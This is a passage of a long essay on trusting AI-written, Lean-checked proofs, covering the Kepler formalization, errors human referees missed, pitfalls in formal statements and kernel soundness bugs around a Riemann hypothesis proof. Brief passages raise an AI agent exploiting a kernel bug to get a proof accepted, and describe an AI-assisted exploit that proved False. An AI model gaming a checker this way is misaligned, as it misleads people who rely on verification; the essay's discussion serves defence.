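Cohn's point is convincing for new questions but too strong for old ones. Gary Miller devised a test in 1976 that, with a later improvement by Eric Bach, decides whether a 200-digit number is prime by a short calculation with each whole number up to about 424,000. Mathematicians could prove that the test never fails only by assuming a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's archive now proves. Anyone can now rely on the test without knowing what a theta lift is. The hundreds of other theorems that assumed the hypothesis are now proved as well. For these uses, the answer was very useful even without an understanding of its proof, although somebody had to understand a good deal of number theory to know that this was the question to ask.

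Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, for instance with symbolic calculation and computer-assisted proof. He says the classification of finite simple groups already exceeds what one person can absorb, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. The comparison is fair as a forecast, but it does not fit the Riemann proof as of November 2026, because somebody once understood each part of the classification and nobody has yet understood the ceiling.

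Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but rejects its ranking of goals. He describes a range from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand and value problems as a means. He thinks this variety has been good for the subject and does not want to tell a large number of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, the view that a proof nobody understands is unfinished cannot rest on a single purpose that all mathematicians share. Those who mainly want to solve problems still need understanding to solve the next one, unless a machine will solve it.

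He does accept that people learn from attempting problems, whether or not they succeed. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. As far as he can reconstruct it, he wrote down the differences between neighbouring cubes, then the differences between those:

```
1     8     27     64     125
   7     19     37     61
      12     18     24
          6      6
```

Gowers found by experiment that if one starts with the nth powers and repeatedly takes the differences between neighbours, one ends with a row that repeats n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This got him no closer to Fermat's theorem, but when his teachers later reached the topic, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise. Leonhard Euler had proved Fermat's theorem for cubes more than 200 years earlier, so an existing proof need not spoil a problem for a learner. But Gowers had not heard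 of Euler's proof, whereas a student today can find out in seconds that a machine has solved the problem.

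## The view that a machine-checked proof is enough

Understanding a proof does not guarantee that it is correct, and some mathematicians think correctness has to come first. They think a proof's only job is to establish that a theorem is true, and that a formal proof does this better than human referees can. They don't dismiss explanation, but they think it can come later, from other people, while everyone else uses the theorem.

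### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

Thomas Hales came to this view through the review of his own work. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the conjecture had a history of notorious false claims. Buckminster Fuller announced a proof that lacked any credibility. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, announced another. Hales published counterexamples, and after a few years the heated debate ended in his favour. When Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998, Hales hoped that a journal would publish it quickly.

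The proof cuts space into cells, which reduces the problem to one ball and the balls close to it. Any arrangement denser than the grocers' pyramid would produce a tame graph, a diagram of dots and lines with a long list of special properties. One computer program lists all the tame graphs, a second shows that none of them leads to a counterexample, and a third proves the nearly one thousand inequalities the argument relies on.

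The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof of the Kepler conjecture, where most journals use one to three. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* reports that most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. According to a Cambridge University Press post, the referees checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but lacked the time or energy to verify everything. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led them, said they were 99% confident in the proof. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006. The *Annals* editors also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs, warning that "the computer part may not be checked line-by-line".

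If a mathematician's result depends on 100 independent theorems, each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. In 1980 Edward Swart suggested that mathematics needed a new category between a conjecture and a theorem, according to a summary by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). The Kepler conjecture was in that position for years. John Conway, a mathematician at Princeton, told American Scientist, in *The Proof Is in the Packing*, that computer proofs of this kind were "not part of the permanent furniture of mathematics".

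Hales decided to bypass the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof, including the computer calculations. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it in 2014 using two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. It took an estimated 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours. The inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time, and a second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands gave identical results.

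Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors while formalizing the proof. The most significant was in the original proof of the "main estimate", the hardest part of the text. They also fixed a bug in the program that lists the tame graphs. The faulty code never ran in the original proof, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs. Each graph missing from the list is a possible counterexample that the proof has not ruled out.

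The comparison with the referees is not quite fair, because Hales rewrote the proof for the formalization and may have introduced some of the small errors then. For the same reason, Hales and his colleagues do not claim to have verified the original. But the error in the main estimate was already in the original, which a dozen specialists had spent years checking. They were right that the conjecture was true and that the approach worked, but they could not certify every step.

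Isabelle verified the list of tame graphs and HOL Light verified most of the rest, so people still had to translate one statement from Isabelle into HOL Light and check it by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project, but a reader who worries about it can compare that one statement in the two systems instead of checking three gigabytes of code and data.

On 9 October 2026, four weeks after the Fields Medalists published their declaration, Hales wrote on Terence Tao's blog that mathematicians had been saying what they value. He values the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Michael Harris of Columbia University had argued the opposite in June. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), he calls the expansion of human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

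Consistency matters because a library of theorems that contains one contradiction can prove any statement. If it contains both P and "not P", then "P or Q" follows from P for any statement Q. Since "not P" rules out P, Q must be true, even if Q is "1 = 2". In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of his day by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Lean's logical language descends from one of the systems that mathematicians invented to avoid it. A false theorem could introduce a contradiction however beautifully it is explained. If the kernel is sound, a formal proof adds no such danger, even when nobody can explain it.

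### Voevodsky's mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky received a Fields Medal in 2002 for his work on motivic cohomology, a way of attaching algebraic data to the solutions of equations. Part of the work relied on a paper he had written in 1992–93. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), he describes lecturing on the paper in 1999–2000 while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not stand as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the correction in 2006.

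Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their work, but none had noticed the mistake. Voevodsky did not think this was an accident. He wrote that a difficult technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles correct ones.

His other mistake was worse, because the theorem itself was false. He had published it with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that it was false, but Simpson could not point to the step where their proof failed. Voevodsky remained sure that he and Kapranov were right until autumn 2013. If both sides had tried to write formal proofs, the dispute could hardly have lasted 15 years, since at least one of them would have got stuck.

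Deligne, who was sceptical of computer proofs, said in 2003, "I believe in a proof if I understand it". His reading of the 1993 paper supports his view, because a person who insisted on following every step exposed an error that others had missed. But few papers get such a careful reader, and this one didn't get one for about seven years. Voevodsky concluded that the only long-term solution was to verify mathematical reasoning by computer. He spent much of the rest of his career on univalent foundations, a new logical basis for mathematics that he designed partly to make computer verification easier.

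Voevodsky also thought that machine checking would help people have ideas. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations* reports his estimate that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, and that the more original the insight, the more checking it needs. Rodin's *Univalent Foundations and Applied Mathematics* (2022) quotes a 2012 interview in which Voevodsky predicted that papers would eventually become too difficult to check in detail and that errors would then accumulate. He was thinking of papers by people, and AI systems that write hundreds of papers in a month make his argument stronger.

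### Errors that readers missed

Errors can also go unnoticed in less technical work than Voevodsky's. Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years, and Gonthier's *Formal Proof* includes the Royal Society among those who were slow to realise that it was wrong.

Kempe's argument for a country with four neighbours, which swaps two colours along a chain of countries, is correct. With five neighbours he needed two swaps. Suppose that the neighbours, in order around the country, are red, blue, yellow, green and blue. If the red neighbour has no red-and-yellow chain to the yellow one, or no red-and-green chain to the green one, a single swap frees red. If it has both chains, they act as walls. The red-and-yellow chain separates neighbour 2 from neighbour 4, and the red-and-green chain separates neighbour 5 from neighbour 3. Kempe therefore swapped blue and green starting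 from neighbour 2, then blue and yellow starting from neighbour 5:

| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | red | blue | yellow | green | blue |
| After the first swap | red | green | yellow | green | blue |
| After the second swap | red | green | yellow | green | yellow |

Blue may still not be free, because the first swap turns some green countries blue, and these may include part of the red-and-green wall that the second swap depends on. If this leaves a gap in the wall, the second swap can reach neighbour 3 and turn it blue. Each swap is legitimate alone, but Percy Heawood found a map on which doing both fails.

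Kempe's proof was short and intelligible, and later proofs still use its main idea. Readers had the understanding that critics find missing from the Riemann proof, and it misled them into accepting a flawed argument. Lean would have accepted the second colour swap only with a proof that the first had not broken the chain that the second relied on.

The classification of finite simple groups shows the same weakness on a larger scale. When its agents formalized the published proof, Axiom found mostly minor problems, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. The most substantial problem was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*).

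The rearrangements of seven cards that consist of an even number of swaps form a simple group that is "unbalanced". Let t be the rearrangement that swaps cards 1 and 2 and also cards 3 and 4, so that doing it twice changes nothing. The rearrangements that give the same result whether done before or after t form a smaller group. In it, the two ways of cycling cards 5, 6 and 7, together with doing nothing, make up a block of three elements that can be split off. The full group, being simple, has no such block with an odd number of elements. A group is unbalanced if, for some such t, the smaller group has an odd-sized block that does not come from an odd-sized block of the full group. The theorem determines which groups can be unbalanced, and the classification uses it to show that no simple group is missing from the list.

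The theorem is true, and Axiom's agents proved it by a different route. So the classification was correct, although mathematicians had relied for 40 years on a proof with a false step. Human readers missed this error, though they do catch others in the subject. *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, 2022) names at least 18 people who found errors in a later, rewritten proof.

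Evidence from AI-written papers is thinner so far. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and that the three papers since retracted, because of a sign error, did not. If papers with Lean code had been retracted at the same rate, there would have been only two or three more retractions, so chance could explain the difference.

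### Relying on a computer's word

Even if machines check proofs better than people do, someone who has not followed a proof may seem to lack a reason to believe it. The philosopher Tyler Burge's distinction between justification and entitlement offers an answer. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Cognition through Understanding*, a person has a justification for a belief when they can cite good reasons for it, and an entitlement when the belief is in good standing although they cannot. Young children, for example, are entitled to believe what they see, although they could not explain why eyesight is reliable.

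Burge holds that people are also entitled to rely on what others tell them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives his argument in three steps:

1. Speech and writing are signs that somebody is thinking something.
2. Such thoughts are signs of a rational source.
3. People can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

Burge held that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes how he extended this view to the four-colour theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's program carried out their own reasoning for them, so Burge counted the computer as a "rational resource" and thought that people had an a priori entitlement to accept what it printed.

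He later withdrew part of the argument because he came to think that believing what others say always depends a little on observation, since people have to see or hear the words. This does not weaken the case for machine checking much, because readers of an ordinary proof have to see the words too.

Burge's own example of a mathematical genius whose explanations are so opaque that nobody can follow them poses a harder problem. He denies that people have the same a priori warrant for believing the genius as for believing Appel and Haken's computer, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* adds that they do not gain mathematical knowledge from such reports. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof looks more like the genius's. But people don't have to believe Claude, because they rely on Lean's kernel, which applies fixed rules that anyone can study and is much more like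 Appel and Haken's program. Burge's argument therefore supports belief in the Riemann hypothesis only because Lean checked the proof. It would give much weaker support to an AI system's prose.

Mathematicians already rely on other people's word for their longest proofs. Reading the 15,000 pages of the original classification would take about six years at ten pages every working day, and people who only want to cite it do not do this. Until October 2026 they relied on about 100 authors and their referees, and at least one of the arguments was wrong. They can now rely on the kernel instead. The objection that nobody has read the formal proof also largely applies to the original, which few of those who cite the classification had read.

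### Building on a theorem without an explanation

Critics answer that a true statement without a reason gives people nothing to build on. Those who think machine checking is enough reply that people build on the statement itself, and Flyspeck contains an example. Its "local annulus inequality" concerns a ball of radius 1 surrounded by others of the same size. Each surrounding ball scores 1 if it touches the central one, and less the further away it is, down to 0 when their centres are 2.52 apart. The inequality states that the total score is never more than 12. So no more than 12 balls can touch the central one, and people can draw this conclusion without knowing why the inequality holds. Hales and colleagues note that the inequality has also been used to solve two other open problems in geometry, the strong dodecahedral conjecture and the contact conjecture.

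Certainty about the parts of a proof can also free people to think about the rest. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor writes long papers on differential equations. These papers often divide into five or six nearly separate pieces that must fit together at the end. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes his use of formally verified pieces as "checkpoints" that let him and his co-authors take bigger risks. About ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check later that AI systems had formalized his papers correctly.

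Some who give this reply also expect machine checking to make proofs clearer. In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a more elegant and intelligible proof of the four-colour theorem would require "more use of the computer --- not less". Flyspeck partly supports his claim. The text of the Kepler proof had grown to nearly 600 pages as Hales prepared it for formalization, and he feared that it would reach 1,000. He then rebuilt it around a better way of dividing space, found by Christian Marchal in 2007, and the final text was about 300 pages. Taylor thinks that writing a proof to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem.

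In these cases, however, people did the work. Hales asked himself every week whether to improve the mathematics or formalize what he had, and until shortly before the end he always chose to improve it. When agents write the formal proof, nobody has to do that work, and Alpöge's archive shows that a correct proof can be produced without anyone learning most of it.

A correct formal proof is not automatically reusable either. Hales writes that his team stated most of its lemmas as narrowly as the Kepler conjecture allowed. They avoided matrices, for instance, and proved only a special case of the theorem that a closed curve divides the plane into an inside and an outside. He thinks the project would need more work before others could use it for different purposes. By contrast, Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz is using AI to help build a shared Lean library for their field. Within two months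 it contained the core theory, and he began teaching other mathematicians how to add to it.

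## Whether a proof nobody has read can be trusted

Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof assumes that somebody ran the right checks. On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge released his proof, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions on his blog Xena to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI system. They are whether the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a mistake in Lean's kernel. People can answer all four without reading the proof.

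### Does the formal statement say what people mean?

Buzzard's example is equivalent to this Lean code, which defines a statement without proving it:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean compiles it because it is a well-formed statement. But ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, so the definition must also require that a, b and c are not 0.

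A false statement like this wastes time but does little other harm, since nobody can prove it unless the kernel has a bug. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Suppose somebody muddles the conditions and writes that for all positive a, b and c *there is* an n ≥ 3 with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is easy to prove. If a³ + b³ is not c³, take n = 3. If it is, then a and b are both smaller than c, so

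a⁴ + b⁴ = a × a³ + b × b³ < c × a³ + c × b³ = c × c³ = c⁴

and n = 4 works. Lean would accept this proof, quite rightly, and a careless author could then announce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long.

Alpöge avoided most of this risk by using a definition that was already in Mathlib. Besides ζ(s) = 0, it has two conditions on s. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page whose claims about the definition come with Lean proofs, shows what happens when somebody removes a condition:

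| Condition | Meaning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on | The statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 | Nothing changes |

The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built Mathlib's version, used a formula that involves 1/0 at s = 1. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the formula gives (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, which has no mathematical meaning. Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not include the condition s ≠ 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If that value had happened to be 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis would have been false only because of how Lean defines 1/0.

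Alpöge's archive also states results about Dirichlet L-functions. These statements were new, so nobody had vetted them in advance. Two of them cover only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. If Alpöge had written "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", they would have been false. For example, summing 1/nˢ over odd n gives the Dirichlet L-function ζ(s) × (1 − 2⁻ˢ). The second factor is zero at s = 0 and at about 9.06i, 18.13i and so on, all with real part 0.

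A person has to read about twenty lines, including the list of axioms, along with the Mathlib definitions behind them. Using a theorem also tests its statement. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality that bounds the sum of the divisors of every n above 5,040. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, which is below the bound of about 39,878. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality in Lean. This would have been hard if Mathlib's definition had meant something else.

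### Statements that nobody has checked

The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to state, but Axiom's theorem on the classification of finite simple groups has to describe every group on the list, including the 26 exceptions. Mathlib lacks most of those 26, so Axiom's statement relies on Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard wrote in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

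He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof does rule out some errors. If the library described the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest of the exceptions, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But a proof doesn't rule out a list that is too long. If one definition were so loose that many other groups satisfied it, every finite simple group would still be on the list, and the theorem would be true but weaker than people think.

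The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, is even harder to state in Lean. A proposed statement, submitted to a collection that Google DeepMind maintains, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof.

Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive in itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before it had finished some of the formalizations. Still, a reader who assumed that "comes with Lean code" meant Lean had checked the main result would be wrong in roughly one case in eight.

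Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a small audit that found the same kind of problem. The audit applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove. All the mistakes were in the sentences that people wrote about the proofs. The sample was small, and the auditors were checking their own work, which they have since corrected.

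### Does the code compile?

Lean compiles code by turning it into full proofs and having the kernel check them, which takes a powerful computer for a large project. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to the 96-core machine, which had 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, which cuts a program off from the rest of the computer, because Lean code can do anything other programs can, including delete files.

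The Riemann archive took 21 hours to compile on a powerful Amazon server, according to Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (in Chinese). Few mathematicians own such a machine, though a university department could rent one for a day. By the next afternoon dozens of people had compiled the archive, and their machines all produced the same raw proof file. The 76,000-line version compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory if Mathlib is already compiled.

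Successful compilation is weak evidence on its own. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a nonsensical proof of the theorem, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct with blue ticks. The proof exploited a bug outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text and goes wrong when the requested position is astronomically distant. The bug affects every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's archive uses, so people needed more evidence than Lean's ticks to trust the archive.

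### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code can compile without proving its theorem. An author can write `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept a gap, or add the desired theorem as an axiom. To check for this, people have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list also includes any placeholder. The five main theorems in the Riemann archive depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second picks an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat related things as the same, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4.

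Somebody could also keep the name `RiemannHypothesis` and change what it means. A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a person writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof as `sorry`. Comparator then compares the challenge with the submitted solution, allows only the axioms on a list, and has a kernel check the proof. The challenge file for the Riemann proof imported only Mathlib. If the solution had redefined the zeta function, the two statements would not have matched.

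*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, reports that Comparator and a second, independent tool both found that the five theorems match the challenge. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

### Is the kernel sound?

All this assumes that the kernel never accepts a false proof, but in July 2026 it did. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with the help of AI, that contained no placeholders for missing steps. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported it on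 28 July. The developers posted a fix an hour later, as Lean's creator recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

The mistake concerned inductive types, which Lean users define by listing the ways to build their elements. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person together with a list of family trees. Because this definition uses the type being defined inside another type, lists, the kernel builds a special type for lists of family trees. Some types also take a parameter that none of their building rules mention. The kernel dropped such parameters when it built its special type, and never checked them. An attacker could use a meaningless expression as the parameter and then prove `False`, from which every statement follows, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

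De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's front end, which processes what users type, would have caught the meaningless expression, but Kumar's code bypassed this check by sending the definition straight to the kernel. Mathematicians writing ordinary proofs were therefore in no danger of triggering the bug by accident.

More worrying, a second checker also accepted the disproof. Nanoda is a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote separately in the programming language Rust. It did check the label, but an unrelated bug in an old version let through the expression that Kumar's proof used as the label. The newest version, already a week old, would have rejected it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

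In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared this kind of double-checking to towing a spare car, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. He also admitted that Isabelle has had soundness bugs. Two days later, de Moura gave some evidence that a second checker can help. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel and had found several, all of which nanoda caught. These were deliberate tests, so Paulson may still be right about the past.

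AI systems have made such bugs much easier to find. Patrick Hulin found another one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026), and the notes for the September version list three soundness problems found in AI testing. An agent that has to produce an accepted proof might in principle look for a bug instead of a valid argument. Joachim Breitner, a developer at the organization that maintains Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. That is reassuring about current agents, but developers have reason to fix such bugs before agents start trying this unprompted.

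### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Breitner's answer was a checker proved never to accept a false theorem. His first plan, begun on 30 July, was for the checker to justify each step in a simpler logical system as it went along. After a few weeks this checker could handle a good part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use, so he gave up the plan. Under his close supervision, Claude then wrote a new checker, con-leche, in Lean and proved it correct.

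The correctness proof interprets everything in Lean as a set. A true statement becomes a set with a member, and `False` becomes the empty set. Con-leche accepts a proof only after showing that it belongs to the statement it claims to prove. If the interpretation matches every rule con-leche applies, any proof it accepts corresponds to a member of the statement's set. The set for `False` has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight parallel threads and executes 69% as many instructions as the official kernel.

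People still have to trust several things, including set theory. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so con-leche's proof has to assume something from outside. Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, shows that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, remains consistent with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" added. These are infinite sizes that can't be reached from smaller sets by the usual constructions. A statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly if it has one in this extended set theory. Robin's inequality is such a statement, so a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is as good as a proof in the extended set theory. Somebody who accepts ZFC but doubts inaccessible cardinals might want to know whether Alpöge's proof needs them. The list of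 three axioms doesn't answer that, because inaccessible cardinals are built into Lean's logic.

The official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a bug in that kernel could undermine the proof. This would happen only if the proof depended on the bug by accident or if Claude had exploited it on purpose. Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program, could also be faulty. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to share a mistake, so a proof that both checkers accept is fairly safe from errors in either compiler.

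### How the checks on the Riemann proof went

Checkers can work on an export, a plain list of definitions and proof steps that cannot run any code. For the Riemann proof, the export takes up about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland's record from the evening of 20 November gives these results:

| Checker | What it checked | Time or state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | 175,187 modules, one at a time | Finished about 18:17 UTC | Accepted |
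| nanoda | Full export | 28 minutes on 80 threads | Accepted |
| con-leche | Full export | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | Accepted |
| lean4lean | 175,187 modules, one at a time | Finished about 21:55 UTC | Accepted |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | Full export | Still running | None yet |
| Comparator | All stages | Still running | Statements matched, kernels unfinished |

The "paranoid" kernel is a version of the official one that stops if something corrupts the computer's memory. The unfinished runs were slow because Lean's own kernels check an export on a single thread. Five modules at first exceeded the step limit of lean4lean, a checker that the logician Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, but passed once Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 stopped without a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition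 in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. It answers Buzzard's four questions and lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export. Maier, however, wrote that neither the official kernels nor the kernel stages of Comparator had finished with the export by the morning of 22 November. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the Comparator run. The two accounts disagree about whether the official kernel had finished, and there seems to be no later public verdict on the long runs for the original archive.

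The question matters much less since the shorter proof appeared on 25 November. Rubinstein ran Comparator on the 76,000-line version at the University of Waterloo, with the five theorems stated exactly as in the original. The run took five hours and finished the next day, and all six kernels accepted the proof, including the default and paranoid kernels and con-ron. His cluster did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran it with the sandbox and got the same verdict. The shorter proof uses a newer version of Mathlib, in which some lower-level definitions have changed. Sutherland says nobody has formally checked that the two versions of the statement are equivalent, although the definition of the hypothesis reads the same in both. Even if they differ, the newer one is also a perfectly good statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

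According to Maier, Sutherland put the probability of something "fishy" in the proof at about zero. The evidence supports him, because an error would have to get past kernels that different people wrote in different languages, and two of those kernels have correctness proofs of their own.

### What a failure would look like

If a proof exploited a bug in the kernel, the first sign would probably be a disagreement between two checkers. De Moura asks anyone who sees this to report it to the Lean developers. Fixing a bug can also expose proofs that relied on it, because they stop compiling. The Collatz disproof lasted three days, but it was a sensational claim and experts looked at it immediately. A false lemma deep inside an AI-written library would attract far less attention, and the library's maintainers would have to remember to use more than one checker.

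Checking proofs independently is becoming harder as libraries grow. De Moura mentions one repository, for the General Courtade–Kumar theorem, with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He writes that outside checkers, as currently run, do not scale to this size. They have to read the whole export every time, so the developers want a more compact format and checkers that read only what has changed. Without these, the largest proofs may get the fewest independent checks.

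A hidden exploit in the Riemann proof would also have had to survive the rewriting that removed more than 99% of the code. The remaining code is short enough for people to search for anything strange. The number theorists now trying to understand the proof would notice the exploit too, when they reached a step they could not turn into mathematics.

A misstated definition is harder to notice because every checker accepts it. People usually find the mistake when they try to use the theorem and it implies something they know to be false or doesn't apply to a familiar example. People use Mathlib's definitions constantly, and many would notice if the zeta function behaved oddly. Tau Ceti's definitions of the exceptional groups have had far less use. A group theorist could test them by proving in Lean that each group has the number of elements given in the literature. Until specialists do something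 like this, a mistake in those 5,600 lines could go unnoticed as long as people cite the classification without using its Lean version.

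## Whether important theorems must have short proofs

A proof can be trustworthy but far too long for anyone to follow. People who think we will eventually understand such a proof usually expect someone to find a shorter one. Logicians have known since the 1930s that some theorems have no short proof, but it is much less clear whether the theorems mathematicians care about are among them.

### No formula limits the length of proofs

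Suppose a theory T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules, is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Then no program can calculate, for every n, an upper limit on the number of symbols needed to prove any theorem of n symbols in T. For example, some theorems of n symbols have no proof of 2ⁿ symbols or fewer.

Suppose there were a limit of this kind. Then a program could decide whether any statement is a theorem:

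1. Count the symbols in the statement and calculate the limit.
2. List every string of symbols up to that length.
3. Check whether each string is a proof of the statement.
4. If one of them is, answer "theorem". Otherwise answer "not a theorem", because a theorem would have a proof within the limit.

This would take absurdly long, but it would always finish. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can do it. Turing showed that no program H can predict, for every program, whether it eventually halts. If H existed, somebody could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so H would be wrong about D. A program that recognized theorems could serve as H, because T can prove that a program halts, whenever it does, by writing out the run step by step. (This assumes that T proves nothing false about such runs.)

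For any limit on proof length that a program can calculate from a statement's length n, infinitely many theorems have no proof within the limit. This holds even if the limit is a tower of n twos, which for n = 5 is already a number with 19,729 digits. If there were only finitely many such theorems, a program could store them in a list and test every other statement by searching all proofs up to the limit, but no program can decide which statements are theorems. The argument gives no example of such a theorem. It also does not show that *most* short statements have very long proofs, a result Zeilberger credits to Gödel.

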